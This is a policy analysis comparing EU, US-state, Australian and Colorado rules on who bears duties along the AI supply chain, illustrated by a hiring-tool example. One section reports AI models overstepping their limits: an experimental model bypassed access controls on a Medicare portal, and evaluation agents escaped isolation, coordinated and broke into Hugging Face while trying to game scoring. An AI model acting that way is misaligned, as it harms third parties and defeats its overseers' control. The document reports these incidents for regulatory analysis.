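The software firm fine-tuned a language model to build its CV tool. It is clearly the provider of the tool, but the fine-tuning might also have made it the provider of a new general-purpose model, with duties under Article 53. The Commission issued guidelines on this question in July 2025. They are not legally binding, but the Commission will follow them in enforcing the Act.

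Anyone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the law firm CMS. As a guide, the Commission considers a modifier likely to become a provider if the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

A hypothetical but realistic example shows how high this threshold is. Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters (weights) and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token. The software firm fine-tunes the whole model on 200,000 past hiring decisions of 1,500 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 900 million tokens.

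| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One third of that | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning for hiring | 6 × 70 billion × 900 million | About 3.8 × 10²⁰ |

The firm would have to do roughly 5,600 times as much training to reach the threshold, so it is the provider of a high-risk system but not of the model inside it.

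When a modifier cannot know or estimate how much computing the original model took, fixed thresholds apply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives them as a third of 10²³ calculations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, although it presents them as the general rule rather than a fallback. For the model in the example, the fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²². The software firm would still be far below it, but this threshold is 63 times lower than the one that applies when the modifier knows the original figure. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore make it easier for its customers to become providers by accident.

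A firm that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It would document its own training data and changes but would not have to reconstruct the original developer's work.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is an imperfect measure of the modification's effect. Removing a model's safeguards may take very little training, yet it could greatly increase the danger. Because the one-third threshold is only indicative, the European Commission could still treat such a change as significant. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional and ties it specifically to exceeding that threshold. Most firms that fine-tune models can probably rely on this description, including some whose changes are small but harmful.

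### The CV tool used as sold

Suppose the employer rents the CV tool after the high-risk rules take effect and uses it as instructed. The model's developer must give the software firm the information required by Article 53, and the two must have a written agreement. The software firm has most of the duties and must test and document the tool, assess its conformity, register it and monitor how it performs.

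The employer tells applicants that it is using the tool, assigns a trained recruiter to oversee it, keeps the logs and watches for problems. If the recruiter notices that the tool is rejecting well-qualified women, the employer may have to suspend it and alert the software firm and the national regulator. Under Article 86, the rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

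The Act is least clear about the employer's decision to forward only the 30 highest-scoring of the 400 candidates. It contains no specific rule on cut-offs. If the instructions warn against rejecting people on their scores alone, the employer must follow that instruction. If the instructions don't mention this, the employer must still provide human oversight, but Article 26 does not clearly require anyone to read the other 370 CVs.

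### A general chatbot turned to hiring

Now suppose that the employer, instead of using a CV tool, subscribes to a general chatbot, pastes in the 400 CVs and asks for the best 30. The chatbot's provider did not offer it for use in hiring and never classified it as high-risk. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) concludes that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would probably count as a change of purpose, so the deployer would become the provider.

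The employer would then have every duty in Article 16 as well as its duties as a deployer. It would have to write technical documentation for a system it did not build, show that the system was accurate and secure, complete a conformity assessment and register the system. Article 25 sets no minimum number of uses or applicants. Many employers would probably not realise that a few instructions typed by a recruiter could give them these duties.

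Teichmann argues that a party's duties should depend on its control over the risk, its ability to foresee it, its benefit from the AI, and its capability to prevent harm. Teichmann thinks the Act broadly achieves this and leaves no party with tasks it cannot perform. The chatbot case is a strong counterexample, because the employer chose the use, could foresee the danger of discrimination and benefits from faster hiring, but has neither the expertise nor the access to do a provider's job. The Act relies on the chatbot's provider to help with what the employer cannot do alone.

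That help depends on the chatbot's terms of use. OpenAI's rule on human review allows some hiring uses, so it probably is not a clear statement that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. A company that banned all high-risk uses would have no duty to help the employer. The employer would still have all the provider's duties, and in practice it could hardly use the chatbot lawfully for hiring. This may be good if the chatbot is unsuitable for hiring, but it lets the chatbot's provider decide the matter through its terms.

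Advertising could reverse the result, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional material. If the company advertised its chatbot as a quick way to shortlist candidates, hiring would be one of its intended purposes, and the company itself would probably be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. A chatbot company therefore has a strong reason to avoid mentioning hiring in its advertisements, even if it knows customers use the chatbot for hiring.

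The two cases would also come before different regulators. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. This would cover many general chatbots. The employer did not make the model, so a national authority would supervise its new hiring system. If the chatbot ranked candidates badly, the national authority would deal with the employer and the AI Office with the chatbot's provider.

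### Disputes over models, contracts and documents

The Act's separation of models from systems works well when one company makes the model and another builds the finished product. Schnurr points out that another system often sits between the two. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, is a general-purpose system built on an OpenAI model, and a software firm might build a hiring tool on Copilot. The rule on written agreements mentions only the high-risk provider and its suppliers. Read literally, it would require an agreement between OpenAI and the software firm, which may have no relationship, but would not cover the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

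AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, make this harder still. An agent may consult a search engine or another online service. The operator of that service may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, and the software firm could not realistically negotiate a contract with every website its agent might visit. The open-source exception does not help, because most of these services are free to use but have no open-source licence.

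Schnurr proposes that information should pass along existing contracts. The software firm would make an agreement with its direct supplier, which would obtain what it needed from its own supplier. This is more practical than requiring separate agreements with everyone upstream. Schnurr acknowledges, however, that Article 25 is largely silent about agreements further up the chain, so information could fail to reach the software firm without anyone clearly breaking the law.

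Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier that marketed its product for such uses, or knowingly accepted them, could not avoid the duty this way. These limits would protect an ordinary web service from unexpected duties and would also suit large suppliers of models and cloud services. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions.

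Bargaining power is a related problem. Teichmann notes that model developers are often large technology companies, while the organisations that depend on them may be small. Article 25 requires an agreement that enables the high-risk provider to comply, and the parties cannot waive this requirement. But the article does not oblige anyone to supply a model for high-risk use, so a small software firm that asks for more than the standard terms may lose access to the model. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withdraw from high-risk markets if the duty to share information seems excessive or uncertain, which could deprive people of, for example, useful medical systems.

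Even a cooperative model developer may send documents of little use to downstream firms. Article 53 requires enough information for those firms to meet their own obligations, but the minimum list in Annex XII is general. It covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. It omits the developer's evaluation results, which go to the AI Office on request. Teichmann recommends a standard "model card", a summary of a model's abilities, test results and known weaknesses, so that firms know where to look. Schnurr notes that suppliers may regard performance figures as commercially sensitive, even though a high-risk provider may need them to show that its system is accurate.

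This criticism is stronger for some requirements than for others. The software firm can test its tool's scores but, as in the Australian dispute over disclosure, it cannot learn from such tests where the model's training data came from. Schnurr suggests disclosing such sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party. The third party could confirm to the software firm, without revealing the details, that the developer had taken suitable precautions. Article 25 does not expressly provide for either arrangement, and if the information went to a regulator instead of the software firm, the supplier would owe its duty to a different party.

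The Act allows the AI Office to recommend free, voluntary model terms for these contracts. Teichmann wants the Office to publish clauses similar to those that firms already use for transfers of personal data. They would cover new risks, cooperation in fixing them and the information a downstream firm needs. A small firm could then ask for the official terms instead of drafting its own, although a large supplier could still refuse them. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the model terms were still only a possibility.

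Guidance on Article 25 has also been slow. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the AI Office would produce guidelines on supply-chain responsibilities and a template for fundamental rights assessments during 2026. A Commission text, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also lists guidelines on substantial modification. The Omnibus has since added deployers' duties under Article 26 to the subjects the Commission must cover. No published guidelines on Article 25 were apparent by early December 2026, so software firms have to negotiate with model developers under an article whose scope is still disputed.

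## The case for duties on developers of the most capable models

Under the EU AI Act, an employer that asks a general chatbot to shortlist candidates may owe all of a provider's duties for that use. By contrast, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois place duties only on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and leave the firms that build on or use those models to other laws. Australia's government announced a similar plan in November 2026.

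### Why start with a few firms

One argument for these duties is that the market is concentrated. A few model companies account for most of the supply-chain links that Cen and colleagues mapped, so a regulator could closely supervise a handful of frontier developers, but it could never inspect every employer and software firm that relies on their models. Most of those firms are also badly placed to study a large language model, and if the law required them all to try, they would repeat one another's work.

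A fix made by the developer can also reach many products at once. If the developer of the model in the CV example finds that users can easily bypass the model's safeguards through prompting, it can retrain the model, and every product that uses the model through an API can benefit. This argument is weaker for downloaded weights, because each customer keeps the old copy until it chooses to replace it. Changes to the model can also cause problems, since a new version may reject different job applicants.

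The best argument for this approach concerns dangers that come from a model's abilities, whatever its intended use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* deals with three:

- expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
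- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The Act covers these dangers only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model that answers customers' questions for an airline may contain as much information about dangerous chemicals as the same model in a laboratory. The airline has no reason to test for that information and probably employs nobody who could. A list of high-risk uses would not help either, because customer service would not be on it.

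*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes a similar argument. It says that frontier AI, unlike conventional tools, can serve many purposes, and that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The gaps it identifies include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of controls on how companies use models internally, and of a power to stop them, all of which concern the firm that makes the model.

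### SB 1047 and modified copies

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier developers in 2024, with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or enabling catastrophic harm.

Under SB 1047, a firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the original developer's duty of care would have extended to the modified copy. The fine-tuning in the CV example took about 3.8 × 10²⁰ calculations, roughly 1/79,000 of the amount needed to shift responsibility to the software firm, even if the underlying model had been large enough for the bill to cover.

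This rule was hard on developers that publish their weights, because they would have had to guard against strangers' changes to copies they could not see. The bill eased the problem a little by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. There was still good reason for the rule, because removing a model's safeguards can be cheap, and a developer that knows this can take it into account before publishing the weights.

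Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold but imposes much lighter duties on developers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan moved away from some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

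### What the three state laws require

The Illinois Act mirrors California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles both. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the Illinois law covers.

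| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

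Only the California law was in force in early December 2026.

The central duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic and what precautions it will then take. It must also explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it uses outside experts, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

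The company chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions, so the law mainly makes voluntary promises binding. A developer with a vague framework may find compliance easy. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have let a court judge whether the precautions were good enough. The newer laws replace that test with rules that a developer can follow without guessing what a court would think reasonable.

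Illinois also requires a report before or at the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. Even a frontier developer with little revenue must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A software firm could read these reports before choosing a model, but it would learn little from them about how well the model evaluates CVs. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to give downstream firms the information they need to meet their own legal obligations, but the Illinois reporting rules do not.

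Some duties cover models that no customer has used. Large developers in Illinois must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York will require similar confidential summaries, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

The requirement for an outside audit is new, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and have access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers compliance with the law, including the company's own framework, so a clean report would not mean that an expert had found the model safe.

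The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover, which is 15 times as much for the same firm. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and people who are harmed cannot sue under it, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. New York will add $1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to file a required disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Bad publicity may deter a large developer more than any of these penalties.

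The laws are less clear than SB 1047 about modified models, because they lack a sentence like the one in that bill that would have settled how to treat them. Illinois counts the computing power used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning together towards the threshold, and so does California, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* (2026). On a literal reading, a small software firm that downloads a frontier model's weights and fine-tunes them slightly has made a frontier model. But the Illinois Act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model using enough computing power to meet the threshold, which suggests that the firm must have done most of the training itself. This reading is more sensible, because the legislature is very unlikely to have meant to treat a small toolmaker as a frontier developer.

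All three laws have also survived federal opposition. An executive order in December 2025 threatened the funding of states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to withdraw or narrow legislation but did not stop California, New York or Illinois. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft bill that would make the three states' approach federal law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

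### Two incidents in 2026

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It bypassed access restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health scheme, and reached non-public files. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), OpenAI used the model for internal training and evaluation, without all the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI said the model had taken actions the company had not authorised.

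The direct damage seems to have been minor. The government believed the model had obtained no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data were aggregate figures that the government had since published. Ministers were angrier about the delay. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, by writing to a general email address. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The agency responsible for the portal took another five days to tell the national cybersecurity centre.

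In the other incident, in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

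Both incidents support duties on frontier developers, because no customer had deployed the models. Better defences at the Medicare portal or Hugging Face might have kept the agents out, but only OpenAI could have contained them or promptly reported what they had done.

However, the American reporting rules might not have covered either incident. In Illinois, a "critical safety incident" usually involves death, injury or a realised catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can also qualify, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On the published facts, the Medicare incident meets none of these tests. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they used deception to do so and whether the risk of catastrophe was materially higher. A developer could easily decide it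 had nothing to report. If lawmakers want early warnings, they will have to require reports of incidents that do little harm.

### Australia's plan for frontier companies

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI on 15 July 2026, before the Australian government learned of the Medicare incident. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) called this a significant shift from voluntary guidance and reliance on existing law. The standards in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* mostly concerned artists' control over the use of their work in AI training, and data centres, which would have to pay for new power supplies and use water efficiently. The government set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to coordinate the standards and expected to legislate in early 2027.

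The Medicare incident added frontier safety to the programme. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models from any company that trains them in Australia. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

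On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. As So (2026) sets out in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- notify the government of cybersecurity incidents;
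- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain frameworks for safety and security;
- comply with new standards as the technology changes.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and could impose significant penalties. The existing AI Safety Institute would provide it with technical expertise, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government plans to put the duties in the same legislation as the July standards.

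The plan resembles the American laws, but its duty to comply with changing standards goes further. California requires a developer to keep its published promises, whereas an Australian regulator with power to update the standards could decide what those promises must contain. A duty to report cybersecurity incidents would probably also cover an event like the Medicare breach.

On the same day, the government published a review of how it had handled the breach. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations, but several only require officials to consider a measure. One is to consider making it mandatory to report, within a set time, cyber incidents involving AI agents and other behaviour that a developer did not intend. Another is to examine changes to criminal law, including an offence of failing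 to prevent harm, which could apply to a company that made no reasonable effort to keep its models from acting harmfully. The review also recommended stronger cyber defences for government and fewer official systems that are publicly accessible online.

Much remains undecided. The government describes frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models but sets no computing or revenue threshold. It has not said how large the penalties will be or published an estimate of compliance costs, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). In July it expected to legislate in early 2027, but in November it gave no date for introducing the six duties and promised more consultation first. The parliamentary committee's final report, delivered in late November, made more than 40 recommendations and discussed the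 proposed regulator but did not change the law, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes.

The legislation will also have to settle how far the duties extend abroad. The six duties apply to companies that operate in Australia, but a model can reach an Australian website during a training run in another country, before its developer has offered it to anyone. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain by attracting the computing used for training. This may overstate the problem, because a company that wants Australian customers has reason to obey Australian law wherever it trains its models. The problem would be greater with a developer that has no business in the country.

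### Hiring tools and other things the laws leave out

The American laws would do almost nothing for the rejected job applicant. The model in the CV example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about one-sixteenth of the threshold, so its developer would have no duties under any of them. A larger model would make little difference, because unfair rejections are not a catastrophic risk. Its developer could follow its framework perfectly while a hiring tool built on the model turned away qualified women. The software firm and the employer would have no duties under these laws, whatever the model's size.

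Defenders of this approach reply that frontier laws need not cover every harm. Discrimination law already applies to employers, whereas hardly any law required developers to guard against their models helping someone make a biological weapon. Australia is also pursuing separate reforms. Its Attorney-General's Department lists a duty of care for AI companies, changes to privacy law, work on AI safety in the workplace and possible changes to consumer law. In July, the law firm Lander & Rogers described the government's programme as more targeted than the ten guardrails of 2024, and thought businesses would need to watch how its parts fit together.

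This reply is fair to the frontier laws, but its strength depends on the other reforms. Several of the Australian reforms were still under consultation or study, and none of those listed would clearly require anyone to test a CV tool before using it. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for broader legislation in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), with protections across the whole supply chain. It also said people should know when AI plays a part in decisions about them.

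Specialised models are a more awkward omission, because some could cause the catastrophes these laws address. The Illinois Act covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It could therefore exclude a model trained solely on biological data to design viruses or toxins, however much computing power the developer used. Yet help with biological weapons is first on the Act's list of dangers. Newsom raised much the same concern when he vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 did not resolve it.

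Smaller developers are exempt from most of the duties too. Under the Illinois Act, a company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but it needs no safety framework or audit. A company that uses fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train its model has no duties, even if better training methods make the model as capable as one above that threshold. Revenue is an especially poor guide to danger, because a new company with wealthy investors can train a powerful model before it has many customers.

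The thresholds do have practical advantages. A developer can estimate its computing before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply, and the revenue test spares universities and start-ups the cost of a compliance department. But the findings in another Illinois General Assembly bill acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require more legislation. A legislature may take years to amend a threshold set in statute. It would be better to let a regulator revise the threshold, and Australia could still choose that design.

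Harm that comes from how a model is used is harder to fix by broadening frontier laws. The developer does not know that an employer will reject every candidate ranked below thirtieth, or that a busy recruiter will never open the lower-ranked CVs. It can restrict such uses in its terms, but it can rarely check whether customers comply. If the law held a frontier developer responsible for every such choice, the developer's safest course would be to forbid all hiring uses, including careful ones. Defenders of frontier laws therefore have good reason to leave these choices out, but an employer's cut-off can still do harm that no frontier developer could have foreseen or prevented.

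## The case for duties on the organisations that use AI

Supporters of duties on deployers point to choices like the employer's cut-off, which the frontier laws do not cover. They argue that harm depends on what an organisation does with an AI system, so the law should regulate uses of AI and mainly bind the organisations that choose those uses.

### The same scores with a different cut-off

Suppose the CV tool ranks a well-qualified applicant 45th out of 400. An employer that reads only the top 30 CVs will reject her, while one that reads the top 200 will see her application. If the employer used the same model only to draft the job advertisement, someone could fix a mistake in a few minutes. The model is the same in all three cases, so a rule about how companies build models could not separate the harmful use from the harmless ones.

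Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued along these lines against California's SB 1047 in 2024. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and concluded that lawmakers should regulate applications, not the technology. Ng sits on Amazon's board and heads an investment firm that creates AI start-ups, which gives him a commercial interest in cheap and freely available models. But many of those start-ups build applications, so they would bear some of the duties he prefers.

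Rules on use do not restrict research or model-building. A university could train a model and publish its weights without a compliance department, because duties would begin only when someone used the model to make decisions about people. Rules on use also work better than rules on developers once weights have been downloaded, because the employer running a copy is still easy to find and decides whom to interview. A state can also enforce its law against a local employer even if the company that supplied the model does no business there.

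However, a law that regulates uses of AI can bind other firms as well as deployers, as two successive laws in Colorado have done. A law that applies only to hiring, for example, can still give duties to the firm that sells the hiring tool.

### Colorado's 2024 Act and its replacement

According to the National Law Review, Colorado became the first US state to enact broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI when its General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced that Act in May 2026, before it took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

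Both Acts concern "consequential decisions", such as those on a person's access to a job, a home, a loan or health care. Neither imposes duties on a company simply for training a powerful model. The 2026 Act covers software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations and similar output, if that output materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A CV tool that selects the 30 applications a recruiter will read is clearly covered.

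| Who | Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prevent discrimination | Take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Developer | Inform deployers | Supply documents on uses, data, limits and testing, and whatever an impact assessment needs | Supply documents on uses, categories of training data, limits, monitoring and human review, and give notice of important updates |
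| Developer | Report discrimination | Tell the attorney general and deployers within 90 days of discovering it | None |
| Deployer | Prevent discrimination | Take reasonable care, as above | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Deployer | Manage risks | Run a risk management programme | None |
| Deployer | Assess impact | Complete an assessment every year and after a substantial modification | None |
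| Deployer | Give notice | Tell people before the decision | Tell people before the decision, for which a prominent public notice is enough |
| Deployer | Explain a bad outcome | State the main reasons and the system's part in the decision | Describe the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days |
| Deployer | Correct and review | Let people correct data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Let people correct data and ask for human review, as far as commercially reasonable |
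| Deployer | Report discrimination | Tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it | None |

The larger change between Colorado's 2024 and 2026 AI Acts is in timing. The 2024 Act required firms to look for discrimination before it hurt anyone, whereas most of the deployer's work under the 2026 Act begins after a person has lost something. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This is only partly right, because the 2024 Act already depended on how an organisation used AI.

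In the CV example, the employer would post a notice that it uses the tool and then send explanations to the 370 people it rejected on their scores. The statute does not expressly require the employer to give reasons, but the attorney general's first draft of the accompanying rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would. Under the August draft, an employer could not simply cite its "internal standards", and if a score was a main reason for the rejection, it would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it.

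An applicant could then ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply defer to the score. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence, which here would include the CV. A review could help the applicant ranked 45th, if she asks for one and the employer cannot show that it would be commercially unreasonable.

It would do much less to reveal a pattern across applicants. Each applicant sees only their own score, and nobody has to compare the rejection rates of men and women. The software firm must give the employer instructions for monitoring the tool, but no provision requires the employer to follow them. An employer that ignored them would mainly risk a discrimination claim, where its failure to follow them would probably count against it.

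### Why Colorado repealed the first Act

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and urged legislators to improve it significantly before it took effect, but they struggled to agree on how. In August 2025 a special session postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). In March 2026 a working group set up by Polis proposed a much narrower law that would start in January 2027. Nobody had yet introduced a bill, although the session was due to end on 13 May, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

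Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI made six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection, and argued that developing an AI model is a form of expression. As a developer, xAI had an interest in defeating the duty of reasonable care. Its argument about expression would be weaker against a deployer's duties, because an employer that rejects a candidate is making a hiring decision, whether or not the model is expression.

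The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first court action under the Trump administration to limit state regulation of AI. A magistrate judge then protected alleged violations from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, had also promised not to enforce the Act until the legislative session and any resulting rulemaking had ended.

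Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It dropped the original's risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of care, which Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes as among the most controversial parts. No court had struck down the 2024 Act, and no ruling on xAI's constitutional claims was apparent by early December 2026. The repeal removed the provisions that xAI had challenged, but *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a Trump administration proposal in July still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

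The 2024 Act never applied, so its history is evidence only about politics. Nobody knows whether its assessments would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost.

### Who pays for a discriminatory rejection

The duties in the 2026 Act are separate from liability for discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform, explain and review. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a firm 60 days to correct a violation that can be put right, unless the firm acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little capacity, the state is unlikely to check many employers unless someone complains.

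A rejected applicant cannot sue merely because the employer sent no explanation, but can still sue for discrimination under existing law. The Act confirms that both developers and deployers may be liable for such discrimination and requires courts to divide fault between them. If a court awarded $100,000 and found the developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%, the developer would owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000. The Act does not make either of them liable for the whole sum, although other law might. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the applicant might recover only $40,000.

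A developer is liable under these provisions only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The tool must also have materially influenced the decision that broke the law. If the employer used the CV tool to choose staff for redundancy, and the software firm had never offered it for that purpose, the employer alone would normally be liable. This limit follows from the case for regulating uses, because the employer chose the new use and the software firm had no chance to prepare for it.

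Developers might try to exploit the limit by describing their products narrowly. The software firm could write in its manual that recruiters must not reject anyone on a score alone, knowing that most customers do. But the items in the list are alternatives, so the manual should not protect a firm whose advertisements promise to turn 400 CVs into a shortlist of 30.

The Act also limits a powerful supplier's ability to shift liability by contract. It voids any clause that would make the employer reimburse the software firm for damages caused by the firm's own part in the discrimination, or make the firm reimburse the employer for the employer's part. An exception applies to a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the tool for another purpose.

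### Home-made tools and general chatbots

An employer that builds a CV tool only for itself is a provider under the EU AI Act, with all of a provider's duties. In Colorado it is only a deployer, because the definition of a developer excludes firms that build a system for internal use and do not supply it to others. An employer that retrains a rented tool for the same kind of hiring also remains a deployer in Colorado, because the state defines a substantial modification by a change in the system's use. The software firm would still be the developer even if the retraining had introduced the bias, though a court could address this by assigning most of the fault to the employer.

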